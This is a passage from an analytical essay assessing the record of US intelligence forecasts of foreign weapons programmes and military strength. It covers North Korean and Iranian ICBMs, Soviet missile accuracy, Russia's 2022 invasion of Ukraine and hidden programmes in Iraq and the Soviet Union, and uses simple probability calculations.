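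The agencies had expected to see signs of a new ICBM programme seven to 15 years before deployment, which the commissioners considered far too optimistic. The commissioners also assumed countries would receive foreign assistance, whereas the agencies had called it a "wild card". Spencer (1999), in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, adds that the agencies had counted on at least five years' warning between the first flight tests and deployment. The No Dong was good evidence against that assumption, at least for simple medium-range missiles.

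Many readers dropped the condition and took the commissioners to mean that North Korea and Iran might have ICBMs by 2003. The commissioners were partly to blame. Keeny (1998), in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, points out that the two countries could have made the decision years earlier, so by the commissioners' reasoning the missiles might appear at any time. The commissioners also wrote that both countries placed a high priority on threatening US territory and were "even now" pursuing the means to do so. Greg Thielmann, who had run the State Department office that analysed such weapons, thought this gave a strong impression that the five-year period had already begun for both countries (Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*).

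Six weeks after the commissioners reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepodong-1. The rocket failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised US intelligence and made the commissioners' warning look prescient.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, at first stood by the official estimate. In 1999, however, the agencies issued a more alarming one. According to Thielmann, they now predicted when a missile or space rocket would first be flight-tested, rather than when a missile would reach initial operational capability. This change brought the threat forward by years without any new evidence about the missiles.

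The next table compares the main forecasts with what happened, using the popular reading of the commission.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No new country able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years | 1995 | Correct |
| North Korean ICBM by 2003 | 1998 | First flight in 2017 |
| Iranian ICBM by 2003 | 1998 | None by late 2026 |
| First flight of North Korea's Taepodong-2, probably in 1999 | 1999 | 2006, a failure |
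| ICBM threats from North Korea and Iran before 2015 | 2001 | Neither had flown one |

The agencies had a correct forecast in 1995 and moved away from it under pressure. Their 2001 forecast for North Korea was close, since the first flight came only two years after their deadline. The Iraq forecast can't be scored, because the US-led invasion of 2003 removed the government whose decision it depended on.

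### North Korea

North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, 19 years after the commissioners reported. Their forecast, as it is popularly understood, was 14 years too early.

Read literally, the commissioners' forecast was right only if North Korea decided to build an ICBM in mid-2012 or later. Nobody outside the country knows when it decided, but the commissioners' own evidence suggests it was much earlier. They wrote in 1998 that North Korea was working hard on the Taepodong-2, which they expected to reach Alaska and, in a lighter version, much of the continental United States. They thought it could fly within six months of an order to test it. It first flew in July 2006 and failed less than a minute after launch. If work on this missile counts as a decision to build an ICBM, North Korea took at least 19 years rather than the five they forecast.

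A defender of the commission could argue that North Korea did not try as hard as it could have. It announced a halt to long-range flight tests in September 1999 and kept to it until 2006. The commissioners had assumed high priority, full funding and foreign help, and North Korea probably did not have all of these throughout. This argument supports the commission's claim about capability but contradicts its claim that North Korea was already bent on threatening US territory. As Thielmann argued on the fifth anniversary, the commissioners were wrong about the new missile states' intentions, the speed at which they could work, or both.

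*The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat* (Cirincione, 2003) gives a technical reason for the delay. North Korea could not build an ICBM just by enlarging its existing missiles. Short-range Scuds have steel bodies, but an ICBM needs lighter, high-strength alloys, which are harder to manufacture. It also needs much better propulsion and guidance, and a warhead that can survive reentry. Cirincione called these obstacles formidable but did not rule out a North Korean ICBM within ten years, and North Korea took 14 years to develop one.

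The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* defends the commission's findings, which it says "have stood the test of time remarkably well", because North Korea and Iran did become more capable and more dangerous. It also concedes that the threats took more than 15 years to mature. The commissioners were right about which country to worry about, and that has some value. But the official estimate had ruled out only a North Korean missile that could reach the contiguous states by 2010. A government deciding in 1998 whether to rush a missile defence into service mainly needed to know when such a missile would be ready.

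### Iran

Iran has not flown an ICBM, so the popular reading is wrong by at least 23 years. The literal reading is untested, because US intelligence does not think Iran has decided to develop one. In its annual threat assessment of March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that Iran could use its space rockets to develop a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". The assessment describes Iran before the US and Israeli attack that began in February 2026, and the damage may have pushed the date back further.

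The agencies' own dates for Iran have slipped a long way. In a December 2001 estimate quoted by Cirincione, they wrote that the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from Iran before 2015. One agency dissented, correctly judging that Iran was unlikely even to test an ICBM successfully by then. All the agencies thought Iran could try to launch an ICBM or a space rocket around 2005, but most expected an attempt only in the second half of the decade. Iran put its first satellite into orbit in February 2009, so the majority was right about when Iran would launch a space rocket, though not about the ICBM.

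By late 2012, Congressional Research Service analysts were calling it "increasingly uncertain" whether Iran could have an ICBM by 2015, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Missile Program Not Matching Nuclear Progress* (2012). In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency gave 2035, 20 years later than the date forecast in 2001. In 1989 the CIA's reviewers had hoped to catch this kind of drift by comparing each projection with all the earlier ones. The 2001 and 2025 forecasts are not fully comparable, though, because the agencies called the threat likely in 2001 and only possible in 2025.

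The 2025 estimate also gives Iran up to ten years to build a missile once it decides to, twice as long as the commissioners gave it in 1998, even though Iran had gained a lot of experience with rockets in the meantime. Part of the gap again comes from different definitions, since the 2025 estimate is for a "militarily viable" missile, which has to do more than fly once.

People have dropped the condition from this estimate too. The Defense Intelligence Agency published its forecast as a one-page graphic and wrote in the text only that Iran could develop a long-range missile if it chose to. The Washington Times (2026), citing the graphic, reported that Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles" by 2035, more than the maximum of 50 expected for North Korea, which now has ten or fewer. In February 2026 President Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States.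 The Times of Israel's *Trump's claim on Iranian missile development said unsupported by US intelligence* reported that two sources had told Reuters the 2035 assessment had not changed. Hindustan Times' *Can Iran's missiles reach the US and Europe?* reported that CNN's sources knew of no evidence that Iran was actively pursuing an ICBM to strike the United States.

Some Iranians have credited their country with more missile progress than US intelligence has. After a rocket trail appeared over Semnan province on 18 September 2025, a member of parliament said on state television, without offering evidence, that Iran had successfully tested an ICBM. The Times of Israel's *Iran likely carried out undeclared missile test last week, satellite photos indicate* (2025) reports that satellite photographs showed scorch marks on a launch pad at the Imam Khomeini Spaceport, suggesting a solid-fuel launch.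 The marks don't show how far the rocket flew. The claim spread again in January 2026, this time with a range of 10,000 km. TVN24's *Iran donosi o udanym teście rakiety o zasięgu 10 tysięcy kilometrów* reports that no independent evidence supported it.

There is better evidence for a missile with a range of about 4,000 km. On 20 March 2026, according to US and British officials, Iran fired two missiles at the joint base on Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. One failed and the other was shot down. Iran denied the attack. The weapon's range would be well short of an ICBM's, although Israel's military chief called it intercontinental. Markus Schiller, a missile expert at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, thinks the obvious candidate is an existing missile, the Khorramshahr, carrying a very light warhead. Observers had long assumed that Iran could exceed the 2,000 km limit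 it claimed to follow, so he thinks they learned little from the launch.

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Iran Launches Intermediate-Range Missiles toward Diego Garcia, Marking First Combat Use* (2026) names the Ghaem-100 space rocket as another candidate for the missile Iran fired. If Iran did fire one, it has already begun turning space rockets into weapons, which is how US intelligence expects it to develop an ICBM. According to USIP's *CRS Report on Iran's Missile and Space Programs*, the Congressional Research Service found that no country had developed an ICBM from its space programme, and that space rockets have generally come from military missiles instead.

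In June 2026, 85 Iranian officials, many of them members of parliament, wrote to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, promising to support the armed forces until Iranian missiles could reach the "offices" of those who had killed his father. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War read this as a call for missiles that could hit the United States, while a former Israeli security adviser dismissed it as propaganda, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*. If the analysts are right, the signatories presumably thought that Khamenei had not yet ordered such missiles. If he does, the commissioners' five-year forecast for Iran could finally be tested.

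### The Soviet atomic bomb

The agencies made their most famous error in the other direction at the start of the Cold War. In July 1948 the director of central intelligence told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and that the earliest remotely possible date was mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The date forecast as most likely fell almost four years after the Soviet nuclear test, and even the worst-case date was about ten months too late. On 3 September, a US Air Force plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the test. On 20 September, while scientists were still analysing the debris, the CIA issued a memorandum that repeated both dates. Truman announced the test three days later.

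American estimators knew very little about the Soviet atomic bomb project. They based their forecasts largely on how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union could obtain, but underestimated the amount. They also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed on a detailed description of it, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test. This spared them many of the false starts that usually delay a new weapon.

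A forecast that counted from the decision to build the bomb would have been more accurate. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American project, warned that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and his scientists needed four years to build a bomb. They had the highest priority, all the money they needed and a great deal of foreign help. Garwin attached the same three conditions to the commission's estimate of five years.

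## How well weapons and armies will perform

Analysts can be right about how many missiles an adversary has and when they enter service, and still misjudge how dangerous they are, because the danger also depends on the missiles' range, accuracy and reliability. The engineers who build the missiles learn these from flight tests. Foreign analysts have to infer them from what they can observe of the same tests, which may not have pushed the missile to its limit.

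US analysts underestimated the range of the SS-N-8, a Soviet submarine-launched missile. According to the CIA's review of February 1976, they put its maximum range at about 6,500 km until late 1972, when it flew about 7,800 km. They had misjudged how much of its fuel capacity the Soviet engineers were using.

Analysts have also credited weapons with abilities they never had. The Soviet SA-5 air defence missile could reach higher than it needed to against American bombers, given how the US planned to use them. Some analysts in the US Air Force and the Pentagon therefore assumed it could also shoot down ballistic missiles. Garthoff says they were wrong. The Americans tended to forget that Soviet air defences also had to deal with aircraft from NATO and other nearby countries.

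These disputes mattered less than one about the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, which affected US arms policy for almost a decade.

### Soviet missile accuracy

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying its first ICBMs with separately aimed warheads. The US agencies agreed that these missiles had a CEP of about 470 m at best. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 m. On those figures, Soviet missiles would not seriously threaten American missile silos until the middle or late 1980s.

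One of the three Team B panels of 1976 examined Soviet missile accuracy and challenged the official figure. The agencies resisted at first, but their later estimates generally assumed a circular error probable (CEP) of about 400 m. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) praised the two technical panels for exchanging views with the official analysts and contributing constructively. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

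Pavel Podvig, the editor of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, found Soviet accuracy figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the arms industry. They put the CEP of the first multiple-warhead ICBMs at 650 to 700 m. The agencies had therefore been too pessimistic even before their exchange with the panel, and afterwards they moved their estimate further from the truth, in the direction the panel wanted.

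Kataev's figures also contradict Garthoff, who writes that the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. The CIA's reviewers came closer to Kataev's figures in February 1976, before Team B met. They thought the agencies had expected high accuracy too early but had underestimated how many warheads the missiles would carry and how much weight they could lift.

US analysts made a larger error after the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of three ICBMs, known in the West as the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, in October 1977. They concluded that the missiles had a CEP of 220 to 280 m. Garthoff attributes this estimate to the tests, which seemed to go better than expected, and not to Team B's arguments. Podvig adds that the analysts apparently mistook the improved missiles for the new generation they had been expecting in the early to mid-1980s, which would mean that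 their own forecast partly shaped how they interpreted the tests.

Soviet engineers had improved the guidance, but by less than the Americans thought. In Soviet tests the new SS-17 had a CEP of about 400 m, and the other two missiles performed similarly. Kataev's tables list CEPs of between 350 and 430 m for all three. The Soviet Union later built ICBMs with a CEP of 220 m, but it did not decide to develop them until 1983 and did not deploy them until 1988.

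For missile accuracy, the overestimate ratio is the recorded CEP divided by the estimated CEP, because a smaller CEP makes a missile more dangerous. The CEP in the Soviet records was about 1.3 to 2 times the American estimate, a modest error compared with those in the forecasts of missile numbers around 1960.

The Soviet figures also have limits. Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, which Podvig divides by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights covered only about 6,300 km, whereas a missile fired at an American silo would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 km, and Podvig lacks the details to correct for this. Since missiles generally become less accurate with distance, the true CEP in a war would probably have been larger, which would make the error in the American estimate larger too.

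### Two warheads against one silo

A silo is a small target built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, so an error of 150 m in estimating accuracy can matter a great deal. To destroy the silo, a warhead must land within a certain distance of it, the lethal radius *R*, which depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. If warheads scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the probability that one of them destroys the silo is

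P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When *R* equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. If an attacker fires two warheads with independent errors, the silo survives only if both miss, and the probability that both miss is (1 − P)².

Suppose that *R* is 300 m, an illustrative figure, and that every warhead works. With a CEP of 250 m, R/CEP is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have about an 86 percent chance. With a CEP of 400 m, the chances fall to 32 percent for one warhead and about 54 percent for two.

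The next table applies the same calculation to the main estimates, for an attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads each.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos destroyed | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet records, first multiple-warhead ICBMs | 22% | 775 |
| 470 m | US estimate of the same missiles, 1974 | 43% | 568 |
| 400 m | US estimate of the same missiles after 1976; also close to Soviet records for the improved missiles | 54% | 459 |
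| 250 m | US estimate of the improved missiles, middle of the range | 86% | 136 |

For the improved missiles, an analyst who got the CEP right would have expected 459 silos to survive, more than three times the 136 predicted using the mistaken American estimate.

Increasing a warhead's yield is an inefficient way to make up for poor accuracy. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a missile with twice the CEP needs about eight times the yield to be as likely to destroy its target.

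A real attack would also be less effective than this. If 15 percent of the warheads fail, as Podvig assumes, the attack destroys 79 percent of silos if the CEP is 250 m and 47 percent if it is 400 m. The first explosion might wreck the second warhead before it arrives. If a guidance fault pushes all the warheads to the same side of their targets, the errors are no longer independent, and a second warhead adds less than the formula suggests.

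### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s, the United States kept 1,054 ICBMs in silos, and American writers on strategy often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of them with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. An SS-18 could carry ten warheads, so 210 of them would carry 2,100, or about two for each American silo. The forecast therefore depended on how close to each silo the two warheads would land.

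American bombers and submarines would have survived such an attack in large numbers. In 1980 US intelligence calculated that the surviving forces could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. But critics of arms control argued that only land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. A president who had lost those missiles, they said, could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. The president might therefore not retaliate at all. Soviet leaders who understood this could take more risks around the world without firing a missile.

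The critics expected this "window of vulnerability" to open in the early 1980s and to close once the United States deployed new missiles later in the decade. The intelligence agencies revised their own date as their accuracy estimates changed. According to Garthoff, they first expected a high threat to Minuteman by 1982, then by some time between 1981 and 1985. In 1978, with the new accuracy figures, they moved the date up to 1980 or 1981. In their 1981 estimate, they wrote that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could already be expected to do 75 to 80 percent damage, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

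Podvig repeated the calculation using the Soviet figures for accuracy and yield and the missiles the Soviet Union actually had. His model is simple, but it gives the same results as the official one with the official assumptions, so the model does not explain the difference. He found that in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, the Soviet force barely reached the capability reported in the early 1980s.

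US analysts also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an American attack. They thought Soviet silos could withstand a blast pressure of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch. In 1979 the strongest silos, about a quarter of the total, could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived to retaliate, some 40 percent fewer than US intelligence believed.

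Both errors made the balance look worse for the United States. In the estimate they completed in January 1979, the agencies projected that by 1988 about 670 Soviet silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, but no more than about 17 American silos would.

The estimates affected policy almost at once. The Carter administration had been seeking a limit specifically on the SS-18. In 1977, when the SS-19 began to look just as dangerous, the administration became willing to accept a Soviet proposal for an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. President Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, often cited the accuracy of both missiles when he argued for the MX, a new American ICBM.

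Podvig doubts one possible defense of the estimates, that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American silos and merely took longer than expected. In the late 1970s Soviet engineers tested a warhead that steered itself to the target by radar, which would have made their missiles far more accurate. The project stopped in 1980, resumed in 1984 and never led to a deployed weapon. The Soviet Union put much more effort into helping its missiles survive an attack, for example by making them mobile.

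### A partial correction

The agencies reassessed Soviet missile accuracy between 1983 and 1985. Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the CIA had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by more than a third, to about 400 m, a figure that matches the Soviet records. A Pentagon official told him that even two SS-19 warheads now gave "low confidence of killing a silo". The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its older, more alarming figure and said so in a footnote.

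The agencies were slower to revise their estimate of the SS-18. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) still put the expected damage to a Minuteman silo from two SS-18 warheads at about 70 percent in one view and 80 to 85 percent in another. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) cited a Pentagon official who pointed out that the SS-18 force alone had about 3,000 warheads, or three for every Minuteman silo. But Kataev's tables give the SS-18 of that period a CEP of 370 m, about the same as the SS-19's.

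Garthoff says that in the same 1985 estimate the agencies postponed the date of Minuteman's vulnerability by ten years, to the early 1990s. That was about right, though it is hard to reconcile with the damage they still expected from the SS-18.

Lowering the estimate of Soviet missile accuracy did little to weaken the case for new American missiles, even though the earlier figure had been an argument for building the MX. Critics had objected that Soviet missiles were so accurate that the MX would be an easy target in the fixed silos the administration wanted to use. One arms control specialist in the administration told the New York Times that the lower estimate might help to answer them.

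### Russia's army in 2022

Unlike a missile's accuracy, an army's performance cannot be expressed in a single number, because it depends on how well thousands of people and machines work together and on how hard the other side fights.

In early February 2022, with well over 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine's borders, US officials warned that an invasion could succeed within days. Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers could die. The Washington Post reported an official assessment that Russia could remove the Ukrainian government within two days and that up to five million people might flee.

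Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its troops reached the suburbs of Kyiv but never took the city, and by early April they had left the region. By late April more than five million people had fled abroad. US officials had been right that Russia would attack and nearly right about the number of refugees, but very wrong about the battle for Kyiv.

War games had also produced fast Russian advances. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (David Shlapak and Michael Johnson, 2016) described a series of games at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which Russia invaded the Baltic states. Its forces never needed more than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital. These results have little direct bearing on Ukraine, which is much larger and had a much bigger army. War games in general can also miss problems that slow a real army, such as broken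 trucks or soldiers who do not know why they are there. Unless the designers have written rules for such problems, a battalion advances whenever a player orders it to.

French intelligence made the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had correctly predicted the attack, while his own services had thought Russia would lose so much in conquering Ukraine that it would choose another option. The French misjudged what Vladimir Putin would do because they understood the difficulty of the campaign better than he did.

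### What the equipment counts missed

Before the war, a simple count of tanks, aircraft and battalions showed that Russia had far more of nearly everything than Ukraine. It was much harder to tell how many of the battalions were fully manned, whether supplies would reach them and whether the Ukrainians would fight.

Some of the evidence on supplies was public. In *Feeding the Bear* (2021), published three months before the invasion, Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer, argued that the Russian army relied heavily on railways and did not have enough trucks to sustain a large offensive more than about 90 miles from its supply depots. He was writing about a possible attack on NATO, but the army would have the same trucks in Ukraine.

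Many Russian units were also short of soldiers. In *Not Built for Purpose*, Michael Kofman and Rob Lee (2022) explain that Russia had designed its army to fight a big war only after calling up more men. Putin called the invasion a "special military operation" and launched it without mobilising. The units brought their armoured vehicles but too few infantry to protect them, which is a serious problem in towns and forests. An analyst who counted the vehicles correctly would therefore still have overestimated the force.

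Russia's most damaging problems were in command. According to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, 2022), a study of the first months of the war, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to one. Russia gained this advantage partly by hiding its plan, but it also hid the plan from its own units, many of which learned of the invasion too late to prepare. The planners expected to win in about ten days and had no good alternative when the Ukrainian government stayed in place.

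Analysts underestimated the Ukrainians as well. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. According to a CNN report that May, the State Department's small intelligence bureau had judged Ukraine's ability to resist more accurately, but the larger agencies' view prevailed.

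### Whether the forecasts were reasonable

In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure*, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien (2024) argue that leading specialists on the Russian military gave too much weight to its new equipment and doctrine, paid too little attention to Ukraine, and were far too confident.

Others think the forecasts were more defensible. Dara Massicot (2023), a specialist on the Russian military, argued in *What Russia Got Wrong* that the invasion plan rested on false assumptions and departed from the military's own principles. Analysts who had studied those principles could hardly have expected Russia to ignore them. Their forecasts were also consistent with the events of 2014, when Russia took Crimea almost without a fight and Ukraine's army struggled badly in the east.

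This is a fair defence of the view that Russia would probably win. It is less convincing for a forecast measured in hours, because the timetable depended on a plan that nobody outside a small circle in Moscow knew. It also doesn't excuse analysts for neglecting trucks and infantry, which outsiders could study before the war. Milley reportedly warned only that Kyiv "could" fall in 72 hours, so his warning was never refuted if read strictly as a worst case. But Berrier's admission suggests that officials had come to think weak Ukrainian resistance was likely.

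The Russian army's failure at Kyiv did not reliably predict how it would fight later. In 2023 Ukraine launched a major counteroffensive in the south with newly trained brigades and Western tanks. Russian troops, now behind minefields and prepared defences, stopped it well short of its goals.

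## Programmes that cannot be seen

Anyone could have counted the Russian army's trucks before 2022, but some programmes have nothing foreign analysts can count, because the work goes on inside a laboratory or in a factory that also makes medicines. An analyst who finds no sign of such a programme has to decide whether it doesn't exist or the adversary has hidden it well. US agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then made the opposite mistake in 2002, when they believed Iraq had a nuclear programme and it no longer did.

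### Finding submarines without sound

In the 1970s the United States counted on its missile submarines to survive a Soviet first strike. They would survive as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. Navies usually detect submarines by sound, but a submarine also leaves a wake and slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. From the mid-1960s Soviet scientists worked hard on detecting such traces. From 1971 the US agencies described this research as vigorous and broadly based, but they doubted it would succeed. In 1975 they saw little potential for the Soviet Union to detect and track the submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

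In Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel on Soviet aims wrote that the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand", given the size of the Soviet effort. It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed some systems without the Americans noticing. Garthoff says the panel found it ominous that US intelligence had learned nothing about Soviet development of such methods. That is slightly unfair, because the panel thought there was plenty of evidence of research, although nobody had seen a finished system.

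The inference is still strange. If a large research effort has produced nothing visible after ten years, the simplest explanation is that it hasn't worked. The panel's better argument was that the agencies gave a firm negative forecast for a whole decade while admitting that they knew little about the research. The members wrote that the chance of Soviet success was certainly not zero. That argument was a good reason to make the forecast less confident, but it did not support the idea of a secret deployment.

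According to Garthoff, the threat never arose. Soviet submarines did carry a device for detecting wakes, and IBTimes UK's *Russian Submarine* reports that one of them followed an American submarine for six days without being noticed. The panel was therefore right that Western navies were too dismissive of the method. But following one submarine is a much smaller feat than finding enough missile submarines across a whole ocean to threaten the entire force, which is what the agencies' forecast was about.

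### How much silence should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an analyst should learn from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an adversary has a secret programme, and a 60 percent chance that analysts would detect it if it existed. Suppose also that they never mistake something harmless for a programme. In 100 such cases, 30 adversaries have a programme, and analysts detect 18 of these and miss 12. They also find nothing in the 70 cases without a programme. Of the 82 cases where they find nothing, 12 have a programme, so finding nothing should lower the estimated probability from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

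If *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance of detecting a real programme, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With *p* at 30 percent, the result depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance of detecting a real programme | Probability of a programme after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

If detection is impossible, finding nothing leaves the probability at 30 percent. An analyst may well be right that the adversary hides things too well for a lack of evidence to be reassuring, but this only justifies keeping the original estimate, not raising it. If a sighting would make analysts more suspicious, failing to get one must make them less suspicious or leave their suspicion unchanged.

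A second fruitless search with the same 60 percent chance of success would lower the probability further, to about 6 percent, but only if the two searches could fail for unrelated reasons, which is often not the case. If there is an even chance that the adversary has found a perfect hiding place, the probability will stay at about 18 percent or more, however many searches fail. Years of finding nothing are therefore weaker evidence than they seem when analysts keep looking in the same way.

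Silence can raise the probability of a secret programme if the programme would cause it, as when something normally visible vanishes. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported the work. If papers on a promising subject would disappear half the time when a government had started a secret programme, and only 5 percent of the time otherwise, their disappearance would raise the probability of a programme from 30 percent to about 81 percent.

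The same reasoning fails when a less alarming cause would produce the same gap. A pause in Soviet missile tests misled US Air Force intelligence in this way in the late 1950s.

### Programmes the agencies missed

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this on not having detected a formal, coordinated programme, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to review US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once. The New York Times reported that Iraq had been closer to a bomb than even the worst-case estimates had assumed.

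The date can't be scored, because American bombing wrecked most of the important nuclear sites. But the analysts had based it on a wrong picture of the programme. They had treated their failure to find a coordinated effort as good evidence that there wasn't one, even though they had little chance of finding it. Before the war, international inspectors visited only the nuclear sites that Iraq declared. One of Iraq's main enrichment methods used large electromagnets. The United States had given up this method after the Second World War, and few people were looking for it.

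The error about Iraq's biological weapons was even larger. Before the war, the agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq declared it had made 30,165 litres. The overestimate ratio is 0.03, and since the 1,000 litres was an upper limit, the estimate clearly failed as a worst case.

Soviet leaders hid a far bigger biological weapons programme. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its work, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found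 this explanation plausible.

US intelligence correctly suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but had little idea of the programme's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics. It had stayed hidden partly because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant need much the same equipment. Foreign radars can watch the test flights a missile needs before anyone can rely on it, but biological weapons need no test that is visible from so far away.

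### Soviet beams and lasers

Team B also worried about Soviet work on beam weapons, which might one day use lasers or beams of charged particles to destroy missiles in flight. It wrote that the scale of the Soviet effort was "difficult to overestimate", and that the Soviet Union's heavy spending suggested it expected to succeed sooner than the United States did. Garthoff replies that Team B did overestimate the scale of the effort.

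Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, briefed the panel. He believed that engineers at a heavily guarded site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, were developing a particle-beam weapon. After the Cold War, outsiders learned that the engineers had been testing nuclear-powered rocket engines. In the 1980s the Pentagon also said publicly that lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan, could attack satellites. When Soviet officials let American scientists and members of Congress visit in July 1989, the visitors found a laser much too weak to be an anti-satellite weapon.

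The panel was right that the Soviet Union was doing research on both technologies, but it treated the size of the effort as evidence of its results, as it had with submarine detection. Heavy spending shows that a government wants a weapon, but it may also mean that the problem is hard. A satellite photograph of a large, guarded building is weak evidence of a weapon, because a nuclear rocket project needs such a building too.

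### Iraq in 2002

Inspectors searched Iraq for seven years after 1991, and the agencies reported no firm evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but they could not rule one out. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, without being able to say whether those years had already begun. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year warning about missiles, written the next year, also had no known starting date.

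The inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998, and after that, finding no sign of a weapons programme was much weaker evidence that none existed. David Albright, who runs a research institute on nuclear proliferation, writes in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003) that intelligence agencies and independent analysts began to produce worst-case analyses with little solid information, and that pressure to find something concrete was growing.

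In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which had built centrifuges, thought they were for small artillery rockets. The tubes were the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness as those Iraq had used in its rockets in 1996.

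The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. The CIA said that they matched a design from the 1950s by the engineer Gernot Zippe. Zippe told the Energy Department's experts that the walls of his tubes had been no more than 1.1 mm thick. The walls of Iraq's tubes were 3.3 mm thick. The department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme said that the country had never built more than a dozen prototypes and that only one of them had enriched any uranium.

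Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, with some changes. Many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. But Iraq was making rockets and would have wanted the tubes with or without a nuclear programme, so the purchase was only weak evidence of one. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same if it were true, so the statement was not evidence either way. The WMD Commission concluded that some analysts had made the centrifuge theory impossible to disprove, because they counted facts on both sides as support for it.

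In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. They also said Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical weapons, with up to 500 tons of the latter. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles and no sign of nuclear weapons work since 1991.

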